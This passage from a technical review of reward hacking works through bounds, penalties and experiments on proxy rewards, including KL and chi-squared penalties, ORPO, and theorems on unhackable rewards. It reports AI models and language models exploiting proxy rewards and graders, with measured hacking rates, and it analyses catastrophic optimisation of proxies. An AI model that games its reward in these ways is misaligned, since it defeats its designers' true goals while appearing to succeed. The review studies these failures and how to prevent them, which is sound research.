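The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers believe that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. They should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\times\text{length of the proxy's arrow}.$$

If the agent's direction is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, the left-hand side is $\cos\varphi$ times the length of the arrow. In the worst case, the true reward is at an angle $\theta$ on the other side of the proxy, so it is $\varphi + \theta$ away from the agent's direction. The true reward falls once this angle exceeds 90°, which is when $\cos\varphi$ drops below $\sin\theta$.

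For the robot, the proxy's arrow has a length of 1.41. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 while both chores increase and 1 when only polishing increases. With $\theta$ at 56° the threshold is 1.18, so training stops when the robot does one hour of each chore, which preserves the true return of 0.8. But the designers don't know the true value of polishing. If it were +0.2 an hour, which is also consistent with an angle of up to 56°, full training would give a true return of 1.6, and stopping early would give only 1.2.

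In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it also gave up a considerable amount of true reward. The average loss was about 10% in the environments with random transitions, 20% in the trees, 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the grids with a cliff. The median loss with random transitions was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss there. The researchers knew both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. Designers who have to estimate the angle lose the guarantee if their estimate is too low, and training may stop almost at once if they choose a very large angle to be safe. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that when the rule stops training, designers gather more information about the true reward before continuing.

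Readers of the essay version questioned whether an angle captures the problem. John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy $U'$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true value $U$ for every outcome, then optimising it costs at most $2\epsilon$. Writing $x'$ for the outcome that is best on the proxy and $x^*$ for the one that is truly best,

$$U(x') \ge U'(x') - \epsilon \ge U'(x^*) - \epsilon \ge U(x^*) - 2\epsilon.$$

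Real failures happen because the approximation breaks down completely in some situations. A bounty on dead snakes works until people start farming snakes.

One of the paper's authors replied that their angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, while people usually judge closeness by the behaviour they have seen. Two rewards can look close under one policy but have a large angle between them, and the apparent closeness disappears as optimisation changes the policy. This supports Wentworth's point about what goes wrong in practice, and it means a high correlation over reference episodes doesn't establish a small angle. Another reader doubted that training a language model resembles these movements through a solid, so the 19.3% shouldn't be applied to such models.

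### Learned reward models

The best-known evidence on language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large reward model in place of the true objective and trained smaller reward models on its judgements as proxies. Optimising a proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, which measures how far the model's answers have moved. For best-of-N sampling, the true reward followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it followed $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward fell less steeply.

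*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Its experiments used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the true objective.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can optimise a proxy trained on a given amount of data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most roughly

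$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, the data no longer support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter model. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. They only selected or reweighted answers that the original model had produced, so they haven't tested what happens when training creates new behaviour.

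Limiting KL divergence doesn't always prevent a low true reward. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, earlier work proved that when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward.

According to other recent work, the true reward does not have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-N sampling with it does no harm. It also cites a 2025 analysis in which the true reward could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

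*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of language models for legal reasoning, used a proxy designed to change surface features of the answers, such as citations and legal jargon. Training did change those features. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation between the two hovered around zero during training and often dipped below it. The researchers took this to mean that the two rewards were unrelated, not that they opposed each other. A designer tracking the correlation could have noticed the problem long before training ended.

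### Are larger models worse?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to worsen as models grow, but the evidence from language models is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same for both, and true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking appeared in its test environment only once models were large enough, a threshold that resembles the abrupt shifts in the traffic task. The hacking rate was 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with less hacking in larger models. But the hacking rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters with the better of two reward designs.

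*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to satisfy a weak automatic grader on medical questions. The larger models scored higher with a panel of reference graders, used as a measure of the true goal, but they did not exploit the weak grader any less. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly counted as met, the share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at all three sizes.

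Stopping early also lost much less reward there than in the small environments of Karwowski and colleagues. Stopping points chosen with a signal the paper calls the *self-internalization gap* came within 0.13% of the best available reference score. But choosing the model with the highest training reward lost only 0.45% to 1.81%, so overtraining had done little damage. The signal may be less reliable, or more useful, where the true reward falls further.

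These results are hard to compare because the models differ in more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, does not infer a general effect of size from hacking rates across models because training, prompts, architecture and tasks also vary. It cites one comparison within a model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, in 13.9%.

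## What does a known correlation guarantee?

A known correlation guarantees a gain in the true reward only if the trained policy still behaves much like the reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies* (ICLR 2025), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan derive a minimum for that gain based on the correlation, the increase in proxy reward and how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's.

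### A correlation over steps

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its reward has a correlation of $r>0$ with the true reward over the individual state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, rather than over episode returns. The correlation weights each pair by the policy's *occupancy measure*, $\mu(s,a)$, the share of its time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The average of a reward over a policy's occupancy measure equals the policy's expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so raising the average also raises the return.

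The correlation over steps and the correlation between episode returns can have opposite signs. Suppose a traffic controller's day is half quiet hours, when both rewards are 1 per step, and half rush hours, when both are −1. Sunny weather raises the proxy by 0.2 at every step and lowers the true reward by 0.2, and rainy weather does the reverse. If half the days are sunny, the correlation over steps is 0.92. But in the undiscounted daily totals, the quiet and rush hours cancel out and only the effect of the weather remains, so the correlation between totals is −1. Designers therefore cannot use a correlation measured between episode returns in the formula.

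Laidlaw and colleagues also use the reference policy to define reward hacking, which occurs when a policy trained on an r-correlated proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. Using the reference policy as the threshold means that mediocre results don't count as hacking. If an agent's true return rises above the reference policy's and then loses half of the gain, its designers should have stopped training earlier, but the agent has not hacked its reward by this definition.

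A learned reward model can meet the definition too. If its mean squared error over the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation is at least 0.8.

### Deriving the bound

The earlier regression left a residual that neither the correlation nor the fit could predict. Laidlaw and colleagues put a limit on such a residual. They first convert both rewards to standard units, by subtracting the reference policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation over its steps. Call the results $Z_P$ and $Z_T$. The regression then predicts the proxy from the true reward, the opposite direction from before:

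$$Z_P = r Z_T + e .$$

Over the reference policy's steps, $e$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $1-r^2$. Now average the equation over the trained policy's steps. Let $g_P$ and $g_T$ be the gains in the proxy and the true reward, in standard deviations, and $\bar e$ the new mean of the residual:

$$g_P = r\,g_T + \bar e .$$

To limit $\bar e$, let $\mu_0$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy and $\mu$ that of the trained policy. Because $e$ averages zero under $\mu_0$,

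$$\bar e = \sum_{s,a} (\mu-\mu_0)\,e = \sum_{s,a} \big[\sqrt{\mu_0}\;e\big]\left[\frac{\mu-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\mu_0}}\right].$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares. For the first bracket, the root sum of squares is the standard deviation of $e$, which is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For the second, it is the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*,

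$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}.$$

So $\bar e$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the bound:

$$g_T \;\ge\; \frac{g_P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The divergence is 0 if both policies divide their time between behaviours in the same way. It is 4 if the trained policy spends all its time on behaviours that took up 20% of the reference policy's time and keeps their relative proportions the same. If the trained policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

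Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the divergence is 4. The term under the root is then $0.36\times4$, so the penalty is 1.2. A proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least $0.3/0.8$, or 0.375. A proxy gain of 1.1 does not guarantee any improvement, because the true reward could have fallen by as much as 0.125.

The penalty grows as the correlation weakens, so dividing by $r$ does not make the guarantee stronger. With a correlation of 0.5, the penalty at the same divergence is 1.73, so a proxy gain of 1.5 is no longer enough.

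### A tighter version

Liu and colleagues later worked out the worst case over every true reward with the given correlation. Their result amounts to predicting the true reward from the proxy, as in the earlier regression. The residual then has no correlation with the proxy, so the part of the agent's movement that raised the proxy has no effect on the residual's mean. Only the rest of the movement can do harm, which gives

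$$g_T \;\ge\; r\,g_P-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g_P^2}.$$

The table compares the two bounds for a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 4. The last row gives the largest possible proxy gain at that divergence.

| Proxy gain | Minimum true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Minimum true gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.125 | −0.12 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.41 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

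Both bounds reach zero at the same proxy gain. The tighter one therefore guarantees a larger improvement, but it doesn't guarantee one in any new case. An improvement is certain only if

$$\frac{g_P}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} > \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The left-hand side is the proxy gain as a share of the largest gain possible at that divergence. This share has to exceed 60% if the correlation is 0.8, 87% if it is 0.5 and 98% if it is 0.2.

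This condition closely resembles the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, with $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as the distance and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ as the sine of the angle whose cosine is $r$. Their rule uses the agent's latest move, while the bound compares the starting policy with the final one. Unlike their angle, the correlation weights states and actions by how often the reference policy visits them. This weighting is closer to what designers can observe, but it makes the distance very large when the agent moves towards behaviour that is rare under the reference policy.

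The same proof works for episode returns if we replace the occupancy measures with the probabilities of whole episodes, but the divergence can be far larger. Suppose an episode has 500 independent steps, and the divergence between the two policies is 0.01 at each step. The divergence between their occupancy measures is still 0.01, but between whole episodes it is $1.01^{500}-1$, or about 144. The square root of the divergence is 120 times larger for episodes than for occupancy measures, while the gain measured in standard deviations is only 22 times larger. In long tasks, a correlation between episode returns therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than the same correlation over steps.

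### Penalising rare behaviour

During training, designers can maximise the bound by subtracting a penalty from the proxy return:

$$J_P(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_P\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $J_P$ is the average proxy reward over the occupancy measure, and $\sigma_P$ is the proxy's standard deviation over the reference policy's steps. The penalty developers already apply to language models is normally based on the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend changing both the type of divergence and what it compares.

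The first change replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\mu/\mu_0$ over the trained policy's behaviour, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Suppose the reference policy takes an action once in a million steps and the trained policy takes it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. With a correlation of 0.8, this action could be 600 standard deviations worse than average on the true reward and still be average on the proxy, because it is so rare in the reference data. Taking it once in a hundred steps would lower the true reward by 6 standard deviations.

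The other change is to compare occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. In a long task, a small change in the agent's choices can greatly change where it spends its time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose level drifted far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a large class of divergences between action probabilities, no penalty on the divergence can guarantee an improvement in every task, whatever its weight. Their proof uses a small environment, to which we add example numbers. An agent spends 90% of its time in states that it cannot influence, where the proxy and the true reward agree. It spends the other 10% in two rooms. The first room gives a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and the second gives the reverse. The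 reference agent nearly always starts in the first room, leaves for the second with a probability of 1% per step, and never returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, it divides its time in the rooms equally between them, and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8.

Training then raises the probability of leaving to 2%. The agent now spends two thirds of the time in the second room, so the average proxy reward rises by 0.033 and the true reward falls by the same amount. The average KL divergence between its action probabilities and the reference agent's is only 0.00013 per step, so a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 would not prevent the change. The chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure is 0.063, almost twice the proxy gain, so it would prevent the change.

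The distinction disappears for a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, because the answer is a single action and the model doesn't influence which prompt it gets. It returns when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next.

### Experiments on five tasks

An agent's occupancy measure is hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the trained policy's steps from the reference policy's. Its output estimates $\log(\mu/\mu_0)$. Their algorithm, ORPO, uses this estimate to lower the reward for steps the reference policy rarely takes.

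They tested it on three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used for flawed rewards, along with a language model and a small grid:

- In the traffic task, the reference policy imitated a standard model of human driving, and the proxy was again average speed.
- In the COVID task, it imitated a mixture of hand-written rules and real governments' strategies, and the proxy again left out political cost.
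- In the insulin task, it imitated an existing controller. The true reward was the patient's health and the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin, the opposite of the case that Pan and colleagues reported.
- The language model had 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.
- On the grid, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato appeared to be watered.

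In all five, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward over the reference policy's steps. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
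|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. Penalties on actions gave no real improvement in the COVID and insulin tasks, while the occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in all four control tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the COVID task, it avoided reward hacking but closed only 11% of the gap.

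The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker than the case for occupancy measures. On the COVID task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on how often the agent visited each state, ignoring its actions. For the language model, the medians differed little, but chi-squared was more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's answers with the reference model's, the chi-squared versions won between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. The KL versions' win rates ranged from 12% to 54% because the model hacked its reward in one run.

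These figures are probably better than a designer could expect in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that the experimenters chose the best coefficient by looking at the true reward, which designers normally cannot do. In traffic, halving the best coefficient for the occupancy penalty barely changed the median but made results vary enormously between runs, and dividing it by four brought the median down to −54. The tomato robot's reference policy was also unusually good because it was an agent trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

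The best coefficients also did not follow the formula closely. In traffic, insulin and tomatoes, the best occupancy penalty had a coefficient of $0.2\,\sigma_P$, which the formula gives only for a correlation of 0.98. On the insulin task, a coefficient of $1\,\sigma_P$ gave a true reward of −113, worse than the reference policy's −73. An ideal optimiser would have avoided this by keeping the reference policy, so this result shows that ORPO does not maximise the bound exactly.

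Part of the problem may be the discriminator, which Liu and colleagues found ORPO trained too briefly. The resulting agents still visited states and actions that the reference policy never did, and training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues' own method, which maximises the tighter bound, achieved better worst-case returns than ORPO in their tests. In the COVID and insulin tasks, the discriminator detected no policy visiting states or actions that the reference policy never visited, but they could not rule out that it had missed rare cases.

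### When the guarantee is of little use

Designers have to know $r$ to use the bound, and that normally means knowing the true reward for a sample of steps. Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. These are training settings, so they don't show what the real correlations were. If designers assume a correlation that is too high, the penalty is too small and the guarantee no longer holds. The bound also gives the gain in standard deviations of the true reward, so designers who don't know that standard deviation can't tell how large the gain is.

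Even with a known correlation, the bound compares the agent only with its reference policy. If the reference policy is within 0.2 standard deviations of the best possible true reward, a policy with a non-negative bound is too. If the reference policy is poor, a guaranteed improvement may still leave the agent far below the best possible true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) concludes that this kind of penalty gets near the best true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy is good enough.

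The bound can also miss real improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there is a task in which some policy raises both rewards using only behaviour found in the reference policy, but the bound never rises above zero. They also prove that for any positive correlation, there is a task in which maximising the bound leads to the best policy on the true reward. Designers therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether the penalty will leave the agent room to improve.

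Another approach changes the proxy instead of restricting the agent. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that a KL penalty is unnecessary if the learned reward is *pessimistic*, meaning it doesn't overestimate answers unlike those in its training data. The study found that the penalty helped considerably with an ordinary reward model. Dropping the penalty for a pessimistic reward is compatible with the bound, because such a reward adds an assumption about behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The safety of this approach depends on whether that assumption is correct.

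### Optimisation without a limit

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens if nothing keeps the agent near a reference policy. Their agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes, not how the agent produced them. Designers fix the proxy in advance, and it contains only limited information about what they want.

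They define a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The first is the best result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. A robot with an untrained network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a highly capable agent that optimises a reward unrelated to what the designers want. This is usually far worse, because the agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

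Let $v$ be the safety threshold and $b$ a level slightly above the average result of optimising an unrelated reward. Let $p$ be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Marklund and colleagues prove that, to keep the expected true reward at or above $v$, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

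bits of information about the true reward. The bracket roughly measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ is there because the outcome also has to be attainable. If it isn't, the agent needs another safe outcome to aim for, and then another, and the proxy has to rank all of them correctly.

With $v=0.5$ and $b=0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. If a capable agent could bring about a given outcome in one environment in a million, the designers would have to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. At one in a trillion, the minimum is 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases are much worse. For a program that maintains a company's software, they estimate that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket includes only the information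 needed to identify a safe outcome, which is much less than a full description requires if safe outcomes are fairly common.

The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that one outcome is good then gives no information about a nearly identical one, which is unrealistic for most goals. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the grouping helps little if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable in the same environments, because the agent then needs about as many alternatives as before. The extension still assumes that groups are independent of each other, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Another condition is that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about.

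Their result doesn't contradict the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, because the bound guarantees almost nothing for such an agent. Suppose the agent always produces an outcome that the reference policy produced once in a million attempts. The chi-squared divergence is then about a million. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy reward would have to rise by 141 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in the true reward.

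A proxy can also have a high correlation with the true reward but contain very little information about it, in Marklund and colleagues' sense. If designers score 10,000 outcomes of the reference policy perfectly, the correlation over those outcomes is 1, but the proxy may contain no information about any others. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for the worst true reward that fits the known correlation. Marklund and colleagues make the stronger claim that one should expect a bad result on average, and they need the independence assumptions to support it.

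Both papers recommend limiting the agent's optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some limit on optimisation let the agent do better than a policy chosen without any knowledge. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, whereas the chi-squared formula gives the right penalty strength if the correlation is known.

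The theorem about catastrophe doesn't cover cases where designers keep correcting the proxy as they watch the agent. Marklund and colleagues suggest such correction as a way to reduce the risk without giving up as much capability. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to models that stop learning before release, as many current ones do, because such a model no longer explicitly optimises its reward.

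## Is correlation the right way to compare two rewards?

Two rewards can have a correlation of 0.999 even though the best policy for one is the worst policy for the other. Correlation measures how well the rewards agree over a chosen set of states or episodes, but it ignores how often an agent can reach them. Researchers have therefore proposed stricter comparisons based on how two rewards rank whole policies.

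### Three states

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an environment with a common state, a middle state and a goal. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 in the middle state and a large number, here 100, in the goal. Suppose the proxy gives 0, 5 and 100, so it is wrong only about the middle state. If the three states have equal weight, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.999.

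In each state the agent can choose to move or stay. A move from the common state reaches the middle state with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise fails. A move from the middle state always reaches the goal. From the goal, the agent returns to the common state whatever it chooses. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one in each of the others.

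| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Go to the middle state and stay there | 5 | −1 |

The best policy for the proxy earns −1 forever, the lowest average the environment allows. It beats constant moving on the proxy whenever

$$5 > \frac{105\,\epsilon}{1+2\epsilon},$$

which means whenever $\epsilon$ is below 1/19. A general condition in the 2025 extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the same threshold. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, constant moving earns 8.75 per step on the proxy and 8.25 on the true reward, so the same proxy leads to the best policy. The correlation is 0.999 in both cases.

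Weighting the states by how often an agent visits them would not have revealed the problem. For an agent that always moves, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the correlation between the two rewards over its steps is 0.998. The episode returns are even more closely correlated, because every full circuit adds 105 to the proxy return and 99 to the true return. The correlation-based bound does not guarantee an improvement here, because the trained agent spends all its time in a state where the reference agent spent 1% of its time.

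### How a proxy comes to overrate the middle state

The middle state is unpleasant in itself but useful, because it is one step from the goal. Marklund and colleagues argue that proxies often confuse a state's reward with its *value*, the total reward it makes available later. They say that a proxy $\hat r$ *conflates* the two if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*,$$

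where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the values of the three states are 0, 97 and 99, counting from the common state. Mixing 6% of these values with 94% of the true rewards gives a proxy of almost exactly 0, 5 and 100. Even 3% would be enough to keep the agent in the middle state. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

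A standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce a proxy with a much lower correlation. Suppose people choose between two steps by considering what is likely to follow, but the learning algorithm assumes they considered only the immediate reward. With unlimited data, the algorithm then learns the value instead of the reward, apart from a constant. An agent trained on the learned rewards of 0, 97 and 99 also stays in the middle state. Their correlation with the true rewards is only 0.51, but the outcome is no worse than with the proxy whose correlation was 0.999.

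A similar failure occurred in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The game ends when the agent completes the level, so it can collect the final reward only once. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the proxy kept rewarding it for being close to success. Potential-based shaping would have rewarded the agent for climbing but not for waiting at the top.

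The theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can visit highly rewarding states only rarely but can easily stay in useful states whose own reward is low. They leave a general proof to later work.

### Comparing ranks instead of sizes

A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the rewards. It would have partly revealed the problem with the three states, because the proxy places the middle state above the common state and the true reward places it below. But if the true reward in the middle state were 0.1 instead of −1, the two orders would match, and an agent trained on the proxy would still wait there, earning 0.1 per step when it could have earned 0.98.

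If a proxy ranks outcomes in the same order as the true objective, an agent that uses it to choose among guaranteed outcomes will pick the best one. But the proxy can still misrank policies that produce a mixture of outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 8 and 10. A policy that produces the worst and best outcomes equally often averages 5 on both scales. Compared with a guaranteed middle outcome, this policy is better under the true objective (5 versus 1) but worse under the proxy (5 versus 8).

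### Proxies that can never mislead

The strictest comparison applies rank order to the policies themselves. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Ties are allowed. A proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is truly better, or prefer one of two equally good policies. This makes a constant proxy unhackable, although an agent can't learn anything from it.

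Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies. The cleaning robot has a true reward of 1 for each room, and a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the eight fixed cleaning plans. It becomes hackable if the robot may also randomise. The robot could then clean the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, for an average proxy return of 0.9 and an average true return of 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic, every day, raises the proxy return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1.

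Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this happens with almost any proxy. Suppose two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies and neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both, and another is worst on both. An agent can mix them by following the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise continuously from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy therefore has the same return as some mixture on the first reward, with $\lambda = a$, and as some mixture on the second, with $\lambda = b$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the policy on one reward and a lower return on the other, which makes the rewards hackable. So $a$ must equal $b$ for every policy, and the two rewards must rank all policies identically.

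An agent without memory cannot toss a coin at the start and stick to the result, so for such agents the proof uses *visit counts*, the discounted frequencies of each action in each state that Karwowski and colleagues used as a policy's coordinates. The expected return is linear in these counts. If an agent can adjust its visit counts slightly in every direction, it can always find an adjustment that raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other, unless the angle between the two rewards is exactly zero.

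The result still holds if the set contains only policies whose proxy return is within some small distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

### What a finite set of policies allows

If the agent has a finite number of policies to choose from, and at least two of them have different visit counts, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. For the cleaning robot, the designers could lower the reward for the kitchen from 1 to 0, where cleaning both the kitchen and the attic earns the same as cleaning the attic alone. Any lower reward would penalise the extra work.

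Designers might prefer a proxy that only drops distinctions and never adds any. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call this a *simplification*, but one does not always exist. When the three rooms have the same true value, a simplification must also give them equal rewards, because it has to preserve ties. That leaves only the true reward on another scale, a reward that ranks the plans backwards, or a constant. If all policies have different true returns, there are no ties to preserve and a simplification always exists. For example, when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is a simplification.

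The researchers also analyzed an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of these policies. In each of the 12, a simplification can tie only one particular pair, and tying any three policies makes all four equal.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a trivial reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it includes behaviour that would never arise in training. A dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would not reward doing so. They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size, or weighting them by how likely an agent is to encounter them. A hackable proxy may therefore be safe in practice, but its designers need some other reason to think so, such as a limit on the policies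 or the optimisation.

### EPIC

Designers who want to measure how much two rewards differ can use a distance between reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed one to replace the usual test, in which researchers train an agent on a learned reward and see how it behaves. Bad behaviour may come from the reward or from poor training. An agent can also behave well even when the learned reward is wrong. For example, if people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C second, the agent still goes to A, and the mistake appears only when A is no longer available.

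The distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (*EPIC*), stays the same when either reward is shaped. Shaping can change the correlation between returns, however, when episodes start in different states. In a task where a point moves along a line towards the origin, Gleave and colleagues compared a sparse reward with a shaped version of it. The two rewards have the same best policies, but the correlation between their episode returns was only about 0.37.

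EPIC removes the shaping by converting each reward $R$ into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

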